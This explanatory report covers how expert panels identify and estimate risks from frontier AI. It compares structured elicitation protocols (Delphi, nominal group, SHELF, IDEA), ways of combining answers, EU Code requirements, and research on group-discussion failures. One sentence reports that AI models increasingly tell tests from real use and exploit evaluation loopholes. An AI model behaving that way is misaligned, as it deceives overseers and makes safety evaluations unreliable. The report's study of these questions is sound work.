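# Structured and Open-Ended Expert Elicitation for Identifying Risks from Frontier AI

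## What are experts asked to do when they assess frontier AI risk?

Expert elicitation means collecting experts' judgments on questions that data alone cannot answer. Analysts have relied on it in fields from nuclear safety to terrorism studies, and they now apply it to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, which can write, program and carry out a wide range of other tasks. Some of this work follows a structured protocol that fixes in advance the questions, the order of private judgment and discussion, and how the organisers combine the answers. Some takes place in open-ended workshops, where experts discuss a broad subject freely without a set answer format.

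In either setting, experts may be identifying risks or estimating them. Risk identification means finding and describing hazards and how they could lead to harm. Risk estimation means judging how likely and how severe an identified harm is. People usually call both "risk assessment", which makes it easy to miss that a panel can be good at one and poor at the other.

### Hazards, risks and a ransomware example

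*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews what safety engineering offers AI developers, and its ransomware example helps distinguish the terms. Criminal groups with moderate resources use an AI system to harvest email addresses at small and medium-sized firms, generate malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and write convincing phishing messages. Each step takes less skill and time, so attacks become more frequent and succeed more often, and the firms lose more money.

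A hazard is a potential source of harm, whether or not anyone has estimated how likely the harm is. Here the hazard is a model that criminals can use to produce working malware and persuasive phishing text. Risk, as defined in ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to safety standards, combines the probability of harm with its severity. In this case, that means how many firms the attackers will hit and how much those firms will lose. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, list two other definitions of risk, "effect of uncertainty on objectives" and the possibility that an undesired event will occur. If two experts have different definitions in mind when asked "how big is the risk?", they are answering different questions.

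*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes that people writing about AI often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably, although each comes from a field where it has its own meaning. What counts as a hazard can also be unclear. Goal misspecification, or giving a system a goal that differs from what its designers want, is a well-established hazard, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) raises the question of whether it counts as one only when the system is also superintelligent and scheming. If one workshop participant writes down "misspecified goals" and another writes down "a scheming superintelligence", someone has to decide whether to count these as one hazard or two.

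*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's capabilities as sources of risk rather than risks themselves. A model that writes excellent malware costs firms no money until somebody wants to use it and finds a firm with weak defences.

For the ransomware case, an identification question would be "In what ways could this model contribute to serious harm?" One expert might describe the attack above, while another might describe something the organisers had never considered, such as a gang using the model to negotiate with hundreds of victims at once. An estimation question would be "In the year after release, how much more will small firms lose to ransomware than they would have lost without this model?" Here the expert takes the scenario as given and estimates a number, preferably with a range. Koessler and Schuett use this distinction to sort their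 recommended techniques. For example, they put scenario analysis under identification and the Delphi technique (repeated rounds of anonymous judgments) under analysis, the stage at which assessors work out causes, consequences and likelihoods. The sorting is mostly a convention, and Ziosi and colleagues observe that many techniques fit more than one stage.

Experts have to list a hazard before they can estimate its risk, so any hazard they miss counts as zero in the total, however well they estimate the others. Participants in the workshop of 22 experts behind Jackson and colleagues' paper concluded that many current risk models may in effect give lower bounds.

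### Why the data do not settle the matter

The AI catastrophes that worry governments have not occurred, as Jackson and colleagues point out, and near misses are poorly documented, so models of AI risk cannot be checked against past events the way actuaries can check a flood model against flood records. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers: acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

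Ziosi and colleagues warn that many databases of AI incidents depend on voluntary reports, so their entries may be the events that drew the most public attention rather than the most probable or severe ones. Even cyberattacks, which should be among the easier cases, are hard to measure. Jackson and colleagues report that the usual portals for tracking software vulnerabilities typically leave out AI's contribution even when other sources confirm it, and that damage figures for attacks vary widely between sources. They also expect the baseline for comparison to disappear, because analysts will find fewer attacks carried out without AI as criminals make it part of their ordinary operations.

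Capability tests are plentiful by comparison, but they measure what a model can do, not how often people will use it to do harm or how much harm will follow. A score on a hacking benchmark doesn't measure how many gangs will adopt the model or how many small firms keep backups. Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so tests could miss a dangerous capability.

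Experts judge what harm a model's test scores imply, using knowledge that no benchmark contains, such as how attackers choose targets and how defenders respond. Their judgments are not an independent source of evidence, however. Jackson and colleagues describe elicitation as partly a way of compensating for weak evaluations, and note that experts struggle to give informed judgments when they have no prior data to calibrate on. Few people also know both the domain and AI well. Ziosi and colleagues think elicitation may be necessary where historical data are missing, but consider its proper use and its limits for frontier AI "underexplored".

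Experts also make predictable errors. Overconfidence leads them to state ranges that are too narrow, so the truth falls outside those ranges more often than they expect. Anchoring pulls their estimates towards the first number they hear, even when it has little bearing on the question. Deference to status moves them towards the view of the most senior person present, whatever the evidence. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) mentions another error that seems likely in this field, which is that experts may give too much weight to a recent, high-profile failure or a much-discussed theoretical risk.

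### Structure as a set of choices

Organisers have several tools against these errors, and they can use any of them without the others.

Organisers can ask every expert the same questions. For example, if every expert answers the same question about losses to small firms over the same twelve months, the organisers can compare the answers. However, the answers are likely to leave out anything the question-writers didn't think of.

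Organizers can collect experts' first answers in private, before any discussion. This protects against anchoring, since nobody has yet heard anyone else's figure. It also preserves a record of how much the experts initially disagreed, which tends to be lost in free discussion.

Anonymity is a separate choice from whether experts answer privately, although people often combine the two. Experts can answer privately and then defend their answers under their own names. If the organisers circulate the figures and reasons without names, a junior analyst's argument is more likely to be judged fairly alongside a professor's.

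Experts also take part in a discussion, which a facilitator can steer towards the widest disagreements or leave unguided. Unguided discussion risks groupthink, where people agree too early because they suppress their doubts to preserve unity. But it also gives experts the most room to raise things the organisers did not expect.

Finally, the organisers can combine the answers by a mathematical rule, whereas a workshop would usually rely on a rapporteur's summary. The choice of rule can greatly change the result. If five experts put the chance of some event at 2%, 4%, 5%, 6% and 60%, the median is 5% and the mean is 15.4%.

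"Structured" and "open-ended" are therefore the ends of a range. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) is near the structured end. It uses a version of the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), in which experts estimate set parameters alone and write down their reasons, discuss where they differ, and then revise their estimates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which asked 272 experts about a preset list of 24 risks, is also near this end. A one-day meeting on "the dangers of advanced AI" with no agreed output is at the open-ended end. Many designs fall between the two. For example, participants might each list hazards privately, then debate the lists freely without ever producing a number. Structured methods can serve identification as well as estimation, and safety engineers have long identified hazards in brainstorming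 sessions built around fixed prompt words. When a structured method is reported to have beaten an unstructured one, it helps to know which of the five choices differed.

### What success would look like

Estimates can be judged by two fairly clear criteria, at least in principle: calibration and informativeness. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. For example, about one in five of the events that a calibrated expert gives a 20% chance will happen. Informativeness is how narrow and specific the expert's stated uncertainty is, whether or not it is correct. An expert who says that ransomware losses will rise by "between 0 and 10,000%" will almost certainly be right, but the range is too wide to be useful.

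The Brier score is a common way to grade probabilities once the outcomes are known. For each question, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. The score is the average over all questions. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Some writers add up the errors for both "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure.)

Suppose an expert answers three yes-or-no questions about ransomware in the coming year with probabilities of 80%, 30% and 10%. The first and third events happen, but the second does not.

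| Stated probability | Outcome | Calculation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | happened (1) | (0.80 − 1)² | 0.04 |
| 0.30 | did not happen (0) | (0.30 − 0)² | 0.09 |
| 0.10 | happened (1) | (0.10 − 1)² | 0.81 |

The errors add up to 0.94, and dividing by three gives a Brier score of about 0.31. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25. The expert was on the right side of 50% on two of the three questions but still did worse than that, because a confident wrong answer adds heavily to the score.

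The score rewards informativeness as well as calibration. If three of ten firms will suffer an attack, a forecaster who gives every firm a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which firms to protect. A forecaster who gives 90% to the three victims and 10% to the other seven gets a better score of 0.01.

Brier scores are hard to apply to catastrophic risks from frontier AI because they require outcomes, and there are none for catastrophes. Even when outcomes are known, the scores barely distinguish between different forecasts of rare events. If one expert gives a disaster a 1% chance and another gives it 0.1%, and the disaster does not happen, their squared errors are 0.0001 and 0.000001. That difference is negligible in an average across many questions, although the two experts disagree tenfold about the risk. A good Brier score on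 everyday questions is some evidence, though only indirect, that an expert's forecasts of extreme events can be trusted.

Identification needs different measures of success: how many of the real hazards the group found, how many of those were missing from every existing list, and how many of its entries were false alarms with no credible route to harm. Novelty is the easiest to measure, because large catalogues of AI risks exist to check against. The share of real hazards found is unknown because nobody has a full list of them. False alarms are hard to confirm because a hazard that has caused no harm so far may still cause harm later.

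When experts identify risks, missing a hazard is worse than raising a false alarm. A false alarm takes some of the analysts' time at the estimation stage, where they can give it a tiny probability and move on, but a hazard that nobody listed is never assessed at all. An identification exercise can therefore reasonably tolerate many false alarms, as long as reviewers can still read the list with care. Calibration scores don't measure omissions, so a panel could be extremely well calibrated on 24 preset risks and still have missed a 25th.

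### What standards and the EU Code require

International standards treat risk identification as a separate step. As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, organisations should find, recognise and describe their risks, including the sources, events, causes and possible consequences, and common practice is to record the results in a register. ISO/IEC 23894, the standard on AI risk management, recommends interviews with internal and external experts as one of several sources for identifying possible events. IEC 31010 lists techniques, including expert elicitation, and largely leaves the choice to organisations. Most of the AI-specific standards predate frontier AI.

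The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has the most detailed requirements. Developers can voluntarily use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Its signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models. The Commission planned to start enforcing the underlying rules on 2 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

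The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) separates the two jobs. To identify risks, a developer lists those that could stem from its model, taking account of incidents, near misses and information from the EU's AI Office. It then analyses their nature and sources, decides which are "systemic", and writes scenarios for each of those. An appendix, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces, puts four risks on every developer's list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Because these four are already listed, what remains to be discovered is mostly other risks, or unfamiliar scenarios within the four.

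The developer must later estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, using anything from a label such as "moderate" to a range of percentages and euros.

The code contains almost no guidance on how to consult experts. It lists "expert interviews and/or panels" as one of eight examples of ways to gather background information, alongside web searches and literature reviews. It does not require private first answers, anonymity or any rule for combining answers. Developers must follow a "structured process" to identify risks, but the phrase refers to the sequence of listing, analysing and selecting risks, which a developer could complete with an entirely free-form workshop. To estimate risks, developers must use methods that are at least "state of the art", which the glossary defines only as the forefront of research and practice. Jackson and colleagues note that there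 is no consensus on what that forefront is.

Before releasing a model, developers must send the AI Office a report that describes how they identified risks and gives their estimates, so officials can at least see whether a panel met and what it produced. Just before the code came out, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) examined the published safety frameworks of some leading developers. The frameworks mentioned expert workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting, but described no systematic method for finding hazards.

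## How do structured protocols collect and combine judgments?

Most structured panels follow or adapt one of a few published protocols. The Delphi method, the nominal group technique, the Sheffield framework (SHELF) and the IDEA protocol all begin with experts answering alone. They differ in whether the experts then meet, whether they know who gave which answer, and whether they have to agree.

### Delphi

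Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, developed Delphi in the early 1950s. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) lists its three features: anonymous answers to a questionnaire, several rounds with controlled feedback between them, and a statistical summary of the last round as the group's answer.

Brown (1968), in *Delphi Process*, goes through the rounds using the question of how many people would be alive in 2000:

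1. Each expert sends in an estimate, along with a rating of their own competence on the question. The organisers work out the median and the interquartile range, which is the span of the middle half of the answers.
2. The experts see those figures, revise their estimates if they want to, and give reasons. Some expected a low figure because birth control was spreading, while others expected a high one because medicine was improving.
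3. The organisers send round the new figures with a summary of the reasons, and the experts explain which arguments they find unconvincing.
4. The experts read the counterarguments and give a final estimate. The median of these is the group's answer.

The experts answer questionnaires anonymously and never speak to each other. Anonymity guards against deference to status and lets people change their minds without abandoning a view they defended in public. The questionnaires also cut out what Dalkey calls "noise", or talk that serves the interests of individuals or the group and does little to solve the problem. But because the organisers summarise the responses, an argument they misunderstand may never reach the other experts.

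Delphi usually makes answers converge. In an early application that Brown describes, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut munitions output by a given amount. The largest answer was about 100 times the smallest in the first round, but only about three times the smallest in the last. This doesn't show that the final answers were accurate. In a 1964 experiment, some RAND staff answered almanac questions with feedback from their colleagues, while others answered twice without it. Those who got feedback converged more, but their group estimates were no more accurate than the second answers of those who got none. Some of the convergence may just be people moving towards a median they have been shown. In *Delphi Assessment*, which RAND published in 1974, Sackman called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

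It is also unclear when a Delphi panel has reached consensus. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) reports that organisers have defined it as anything from 51% to 80% agreement. The European Food Safety Authority's version of Delphi avoids this problem. Experts give probability distributions instead of single figures, and the organisers stop after a fixed number of rounds and average the distributions.

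### The nominal group technique

Andre Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven developed the nominal group technique in the late 1960s for meetings that need to produce and rank ideas. The group is "nominal" at first because the participants sit in the same room but start by working separately.

A group might be asked, "How could criminals use this model?" Everyone first writes down ideas in silence for several minutes, so that the first speaker doesn't set the direction for everyone else and nobody forgets an idea while waiting to talk. The facilitator then goes around the table, taking one idea from each person and writing it where everyone can see it, until the lists run out. Debate isn't allowed during this stage, so confident participants don't get more time to speak than shy ones. The group then discusses each idea, mainly to clarify it and merge duplicates. Finally, each person privately ranks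 the ideas, and the facilitator adds up the rankings.

Participants rank the ideas privately but generally read their own ideas aloud, so they may leave out one that sounds foolish or would embarrass an employer. This is less of a worry in Delphi. The participants don't need to agree. They produce a list ranked by how important they consider each idea, so an idea's rank is not an estimate of its probability.

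### SHELF

In SHELF, the experts finish by negotiating an agreement, usually face to face. Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, statisticians at the University of Sheffield, designed it to produce a probability distribution, a curve showing how likely each possible value is. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (O'Hagan, 2019) describes a one-day workshop that O'Hagan ran for a British government project, where five experts judged how much the rate of long-term physical illness among people aged 85 and over would change by 2035.

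Before the workshop, the organisers compile a dossier of the evidence and ask the experts to add to it. The dossier counters availability bias, the tendency to rely on whatever comes to mind most easily, which for an expert is often recent evidence or their own research. O'Hagan recommends inviting four to eight experts and leaving out anyone who would defer to another invitee. At the workshop, the experts practise on a training question and agree on exactly what the real question means.

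Each expert then privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values. The facilitator asks them to imagine hearing that the true value was just outside that range. If they would believe the report, they should widen the range. This check is the main defence against overconfidence. Next they write down a median, the value that the truth is equally likely to be above or below. Then they write down the quartiles, which split each half into two equally likely parts.

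The facilitator doesn't suggest any numbers during this stage because experts could anchor on them. O'Hagan tested anchoring on people taking his courses by asking for the probability that England and Wales had more than 8 million Muslims in 2011, and the probability that they had more than 2 million. About 90 people answered in each order. Those asked about 8 million first gave higher probabilities on both questions, on average. Experts can also anchor on their own earlier answers, but they name a value on each side of the median before choosing it, so the two effects should roughly cancel out.

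O'Hagan prefers quartiles to 95% ranges because people seem to treat "95% sure" as a vague way of saying "very sure". In another of his exercises, participants imagined driving a customer to Heathrow and gave upper limits for the journey time. Their first answer averaged about 90 minutes whether he asked them to be "95% sure" or "almost sure" of the limit. This was a single small sample, but it suggests caution about any method that takes the ends of a 95% range literally.

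The experts then show each other their answers and explain them. The facilitator encourages quieter experts to speak and moves the discussion on when people start repeating themselves. The written record includes the arguments but not who made them, although everyone in the room knows. A forceful personality can still sway the group at this point, so O'Hagan considers the facilitator's skill as important as the experts' knowledge. The SHELF website, however, suggests that an untrained facilitator could run a competent session by following the documentation carefully.

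Finally, the experts agree on a distribution, though they don't have to hold the same beliefs. The facilitator asks them what a "rational impartial observer" would think after seeing all the private answers and listening to the discussion. O'Hagan also recommends changing the form of the question, for example to how likely the value is to exceed 4%, because experts who have already given medians tend to negotiate a compromise between them. Software fits a curve to the agreed figures, and the experts check that it makes sense.

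Some panels change the order of these steps. In *Update of the Scientific Opinion on the risks to plant health*, European food safety experts agreed on the outer limits as a group before anyone gave a median, so their medians were not independent of the discussion.

### IDEA

IDEA combines two private rounds, as in Delphi, with a proper discussion between them, and the organisers then combine the final answers by formula.

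For quantities, each estimate usually has four parts. Suppose the question is how many of 1,000 small firms will suffer a ransomware attack next year. The expert gives:

1. the lowest plausible number (20);
2. the highest plausible number (50);
3. a best guess (30);
4. their confidence that the truth lies between the two bounds (60%).

The IDEA protocol asks experts for lower and upper bounds first so that they consider how the number could turn out low or high before they anchor on a best guess. It also lets them choose their own confidence level, to reduce overconfidence. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) cites research that found people are less overconfident this way than when they are asked for a range with a set confidence level, such as 80%.

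This means that one expert's bounds may represent 60% confidence and another's 95%, so the organisers rescale them all to a common level, often 80%. They multiply the distance from the best guess to each bound by 80 and divide it by the stated confidence:

- New lower bound: 30 − (30 − 20) × 80/60 = about 16.7
- New upper bound: 30 + (50 − 30) × 80/60 = about 56.7

If an expert gave the same bounds with 95% confidence, rescaling would narrow the range to about 21.6 to 46.8. If rescaling produces an impossible value, such as a negative number of firms, the organisers cut the range off at zero.

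The arithmetic is crude because it assumes that confidence grows in proportion to the width of the range. If the expert's uncertainty followed a bell curve on each side of the best guess, the 80% bounds would be about 15 and 60. Hemming and colleagues found that more elaborate methods made little difference to the charts or the discussion. Experts also see their rescaled bounds and can correct them in the second round.

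The discussion is partly meant to catch mistakes that would remain if the first-round answers were simply averaged. Hemming and colleagues asked 76 people, split into eight groups, about future conditions on the Great Barrier Reef. Each group received anonymised charts of its members' estimates. Members then had ten days to send in comments, which a facilitator collated and circulated by email. One participant corrected their estimate of the density of a coral-eating starfish from 60 to 0.6. Another realised they had misjudged the location of a reef and lowered their estimate. Two of the 14 questions turned out to be ambiguous, and the facilitator reworded them.

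Everyone then answers again in private. They can keep their original answers and don't have to reach agreement. Marcoci, Vercammen and colleagues (2022), in *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, see this as a way to get the benefits of discussion without the pressure to conform. They add that keeping estimates anonymous removes some social biases but probably not all. In a face-to-face discussion, for instance, people may well guess from the arguments who gave which estimate.

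For one-off events, such as a ransomware gang shutting down a national health service next year, experts using IDEA give a lowest, highest and best probability, but usually no confidence level. The bounds are harder to interpret here because the event will either happen or not, and no "true probability" will ever be observed to check them against. Many practitioners ask for the bounds anyway, hoping this makes experts think harder about the best guess. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, say that this needs more research.

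### Averaging the answers

Suppose five experts have each given a probability for the health service shutdown, and the organisers want one number. They could take the mean or the median, or average the odds.

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so 60% becomes 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. For the earlier example of 2%, 4%, 5%, 6% and 60%, the odds are about 0.020, 0.042, 0.053, 0.064 and 1.5. Their geometric mean is the fifth root of their product, which is about 0.084. Dividing that by one plus itself (0.084/1.084) turns it back into a probability, about 7.8%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting back, as statisticians often do, gives the same answer.

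The table shows what happens when one expert out of five gives an unusual answer.

| Experts' probabilities | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 4%, 5%, 6%, 8% | 5.0% | 5% | 4.6% |
| 2%, 4%, 5%, 6%, 60% | 15.4% | 5% | 7.8% |
| 0.001%, 4%, 5%, 6%, 8% | 4.6% | 5% | 1.0% |

A high outlier has the most effect on the mean. In the second row, the expert who said 60% accounts for 12 of the mean's 15.4 percentage points. The median doesn't change, which is useful if that expert misread the question but harmful if they knew something the others didn't.

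A very low outlier affects the geometric mean of the odds much more than the mean. If four experts say 5% and a fifth says 0.001%, the mean is 4%, but the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of about 1%. Measured by the ratio of the odds, 0.001% is as far below 5% as 99.6% is above it. An answer of exactly zero would make the whole result zero, so analysts replace zeros with a small positive number, and their choice of number can have a large effect on the result. This matters for catastrophic risks, where one expert may well say "one in 100,000" while another says "one in 20".

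None of the three is always best. Hanea and colleagues note that the mean often drifts towards 50%, and that averaging the log odds has performed better than other simple rules in earlier studies. They compared a range of rules on three sets of forecasts with known outcomes and found that most performed similarly, though the majority did better than the plain mean or median. Many of their rules gave more weight to some experts, such as those who offered more distinct reasons. Organisers can also weight experts by their scores on test questions, as volcanologists do.

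Hemming and colleagues combined experts' ranges by averaging the lower bounds, best guesses and upper bounds separately. This method is easy to follow, but it can hide disagreement. If one expert gives a range of 0 to 10 and another gives 90 to 100, the average is 45 to 55, which neither of them believes. Averaging their probability curves instead would leave a hump at each end and make the disagreement obvious.

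### Formula or negotiation?

Combining judgments with a formula is quick, anyone can check the calculation, and it doesn't require experts to agree. O'Hagan objects that the result doesn't represent anybody's belief, asking, "Whose probability distribution is this?" The choice of formula is also somewhat arbitrary. He cites a proof that no fixed rule can satisfy two seemingly reasonable consistency conditions at once.

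Experts who negotiate can give a good argument more weight than a bad one, which an equal-weight average of their final answers can't do directly. But they may also settle on a narrow range just because they were trying to agree. Soares and colleagues warn that consensus methods can make uncertainty look smaller than it is, and suggest that these methods may be less suitable for decisions about further research, which depend on knowing where experts differ.

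The impartial observer is supposed to prevent this, and O'Hagan reports that his experts have never failed to agree on what the observer would think. That could be because the idea works, or because people with a deadline and a facilitator find a way to agree. His illness workshop shows how hard it is to tell. The group gave a 20% chance that the rate would rise by more than 4%, although only one of the five experts had privately put the chance below 25%. O'Hagan says he questioned the figure and the experts had reasons for it, but admits the written record doesn't include those reasons.

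Soares and colleagues found "little to no empirical evidence" for preferring one approach to another. O'Hagan notes that a fair test would need to assign many real experts to protocols at random and have them answer many questions whose answers later become known. In the meantime, it seems sensible to publish the private answers alongside the combined figure, whichever method produced it, because a reader who sees only "15.4%" can't tell whether five experts roughly agreed or one gave a much higher estimate than the others.

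### Somebody has already chosen the questions

All of these procedures start after the organisers have chosen which quantities to ask about. This earlier stage, often called scoping, has much less structure. Experts using SHELF or IDEA can clarify the wording of the questions, but they normally estimate the quantities they are given.

Scoping includes working out which quantities experts can sensibly judge. O'Hagan's client wanted to know how many long-term conditions people over 85 would have in 2035. He split this into the rate in 2012, the change in the rate, and the size of the population in 2035. Good data existed for the first and last, so the experts only had to judge the change in the rate. When there are too many quantities to cover properly, organisers can roughly estimate them all, see which affect the final answer most, and ask the experts about those.

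Scoping also decides which causes and outcomes the analysis includes. *Co‐designing and building an expert‐elicited non‐parametric Bayesian network model* (Hanea, Hilton and colleagues, 2022) describes this step in unusual detail for a parasite that threatens New Zealand's oysters. The researchers who needed the analysis drafted a diagram of what influences the parasite's spread and sent it to 20 experts, who each commented separately. Most comments were easy to accommodate, but four experts were so critical that the team held an unplanned one-day workshop, where it settled the diagram and identified where data were missing. The team widened the original endpoint, an "outbreak", because infected oysters can look healthy and release parasites for years before anyone notices an outbreak.

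The team then used the diagram to determine what to ask and wrote more than 100 estimation questions, which 18 experts answered using IDEA. Hanea and her co-authors call the diagram stage only "semistructured", partly because two diagrams can't be averaged. The experts have to agree on one diagram, which exposes them to the social pressures that IDEA's private estimates are meant to avoid.

Researchers at the non-profit SaferAI follow the same order for AI-enabled cyberattacks in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They list types of attacker, target and method of attack, using established classifications where they can, and choose the combinations that seem most relevant as scenarios. They then break each scenario down into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that each step succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. The experts estimate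 only these parameters, so they give no estimates for attacks outside the chosen scenarios.

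## What happens when experts discuss risks freely?

Protocols such as Delphi and IDEA restrict conversation, although conversation is the obvious reason to bring experts together. A malware analyst may know how ransomware spreads, an insurer how often small firms' backups fail, and a detective how gangs choose their victims. None of them alone can judge the harm from a new AI model, but together they might. They can also catch each other's mistakes, as experts did in the Great Barrier Reef study. One person's half-formed idea can lead someone else to a better one. Experts can also object to the question itself, as the oyster specialists did.

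Discussion can improve accuracy too. In an experiment that Joaquin Navajas and colleagues published in 2018, 5,180 people at a public event in Buenos Aires answered general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Everyone first answered alone, then talked in groups of five and tried to agree. The average of four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of the whole crowd's first answers. The discussion wasn't entirely free, since people had committed to a private answer first and the researchers combined the groups' answers by formula.

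Other experiments have found several ways in which free discussion goes wrong.

### Talking about what everyone already knows

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) had groups of four students choose between three invented candidates for student president. Each candidate's profile had 16 items. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, B and C had four of each, and the remaining items were neutral, so A was the best choice for anyone who had read every item.

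In some groups, everyone read everything. In others, each member read only two of A's good points but all four of its bad ones. Each of the four members read a different pair of good points, so together they knew all eight. In one set of these groups, the descriptions made B look best to everyone. In another, they made B look best to two members and C look best to the other two.

| What members read | Members preferring A before discussion | Members preferring A after discussion | Groups choosing A |
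|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67% | 85% | 83% of 18 |
| Partial, favouring B | 25% | 20% | 24% of 21 |
| Partial, split between B and C | 21% | 17% | 12% of 17 |

The groups with partial information could have worked out that A was best by telling each other what they had read, and members knew that others might have different information. But A was slightly less popular after the discussion than before it. Only seven of these 38 groups chose A, and all seven included at least two members who had preferred A beforehand.

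Stasser and Titus explain this partly by probability. Suppose each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that only one person knows comes up 30% of the time. If all four members know it, the chance that at least one mentions it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. People also tend to argue for the option they already prefer, which makes facts against it even less likely to come up. After the discussions, members of the groups with partial information remembered more of the winner's good points than before, although most of them had already read those points.

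Stasser and Titus had expected groups split between B and C to examine the evidence more thoroughly. The groups didn't, so disagreement isn't enough to make a group more thorough if nobody is arguing for the right answer.

Later studies found broadly similar results. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more of their discussion on facts that every member already knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. In a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies, Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that groups whose members each held different pieces of the answer were eight times less likely to find it than groups with full information.

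The researchers in these experiments chose which facts to give every member so that those facts would mislead the group. The experiments show that a group can fail in this way, but not how often real panels do. The danger for an AI risk panel is greatest when everyone has read the same few prominent reports and only the insurer knows that the backups don't work.

### Ideas lost while waiting to speak

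Alex Osborn, the advertising executive who popularised brainstorming, claimed in 1957 that the average person could think of twice as many ideas in a group as alone. Researchers have tested this by comparing a group that talks with the same number of people working separately. The researchers pool the separate lists and count duplicates only once.

*Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 such experiments. In 18 of them, people working separately produced more ideas than groups did. The other four, which all used groups of two, found no difference.

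In the first of the researchers' own experiments, 48 German schoolboys spent 15 minutes suggesting ways to improve relations between Germans and foreign "guest workers". Some expected to be judged individually and others as a group. Among those who expected to be judged individually, four boys working separately produced about 84 different ideas, compared with 32 for four boys talking together. The average idea was about as original and practical in either setting, but the boys working separately had more good ideas, about 13 compared with three.

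This could have happened because people in groups leave the work to others. People produced modestly more ideas when they expected to be assessed individually, but the gap between groups and people working separately remained large. Fear of criticism could also have contributed. Students working alone produced far fewer ideas when they believed that judges were listening or that other students would watch a recording. But an audience also reduced output in groups, so this fear didn't seem to explain much of the gap.

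Diehl and Stroebe then tested whether the problem was having to take turns. They put students in separate rooms with microphones and lights that showed when someone else was speaking. Some had to wait until the lights were off before they spoke, while others could ignore the lights.

| Condition | Ideas per four people |
|---|---|
| Talking around a table | 56 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, hearing each other | 38 |
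| Separate rooms, taking turns, not hearing each other | 46 |
| Separate rooms, speaking freely, not hearing each other | 103 |
| Working alone | 106 |

Taking turns roughly halved the number of ideas, even when students couldn't hear anyone else. Each condition had only three groups, but the difference was very large. Hearing other people's ideas had no measurable benefit, which counts against the hope that group members will build on each other's suggestions. The groups hadn't run out of time either, since people talked for only 73% of the session around the table. Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx suggest in *Production blocking and idea generation* that waiting interrupts people's thinking as they come up with ideas.

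In *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, a meta-analysis of the earlier experiments, Mullen, Johnson and Salas (1991) found that the loss was greater in larger groups, when an experimenter was present, and when people spoke their ideas aloud instead of writing them down. Stroebe and Diehl reviewed ways of reducing the loss and found that even the best only brought people in groups up to what they would have achieved alone. They attributed the continued popularity of group brainstorming to an "illusion of group effectivity".

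For risk identification, this is a good reason to have experts write down the hazards they see before the meeting. The meeting is still worth holding, because counting ideas doesn't capture everything a discussion can contribute. For example, a group might notice that two hazards could combine into something much worse. That would add only one item to the list, even though it may be the most important one.

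### Deference, groupthink and justified agreement

People may also keep quiet because of who else is in the room. Diehl and Stroebe describe an experiment by Collaros and Anderson in which some members of brainstorming groups believed that everyone else had experience of such groups. These members produced the fewest ideas and reported more reluctance to speak. Members who believed that one unidentified person was experienced produced more ideas, and those who were told nothing about experience produced the most. Collaros and Anderson attributed this to social inhibition, but Diehl and Stroebe point out that people may also have thought the experts didn't need their help. Either way, a panel that invites an eminent professor could lose some of its junior members' ideas.

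People also conform when there is no expert to defer to. In the 1930s Muzafer Sherif put people in a completely dark room with a fixed point of light, which appears to move because there is nothing to compare it with. People who first estimated its movement alone gave quite different answers. When they then gave their estimates aloud in groups of two or three, their estimates converged within three sessions.

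In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), the Yale psychologist Irving Janis argued that close-knit groups can put unity ahead of a realistic look at the alternatives. He believed this had happened in several American foreign policy failures, including the lack of preparation for the attack on Pearl Harbor, the advance into North Korea in 1950, the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961 and the escalation of the Vietnam War. Before the Bay of Pigs, President Kennedy's adviser Arthur Schlesinger opposed the invasion in a private memo but said little in the meetings, and he later reproached himself for staying quiet.

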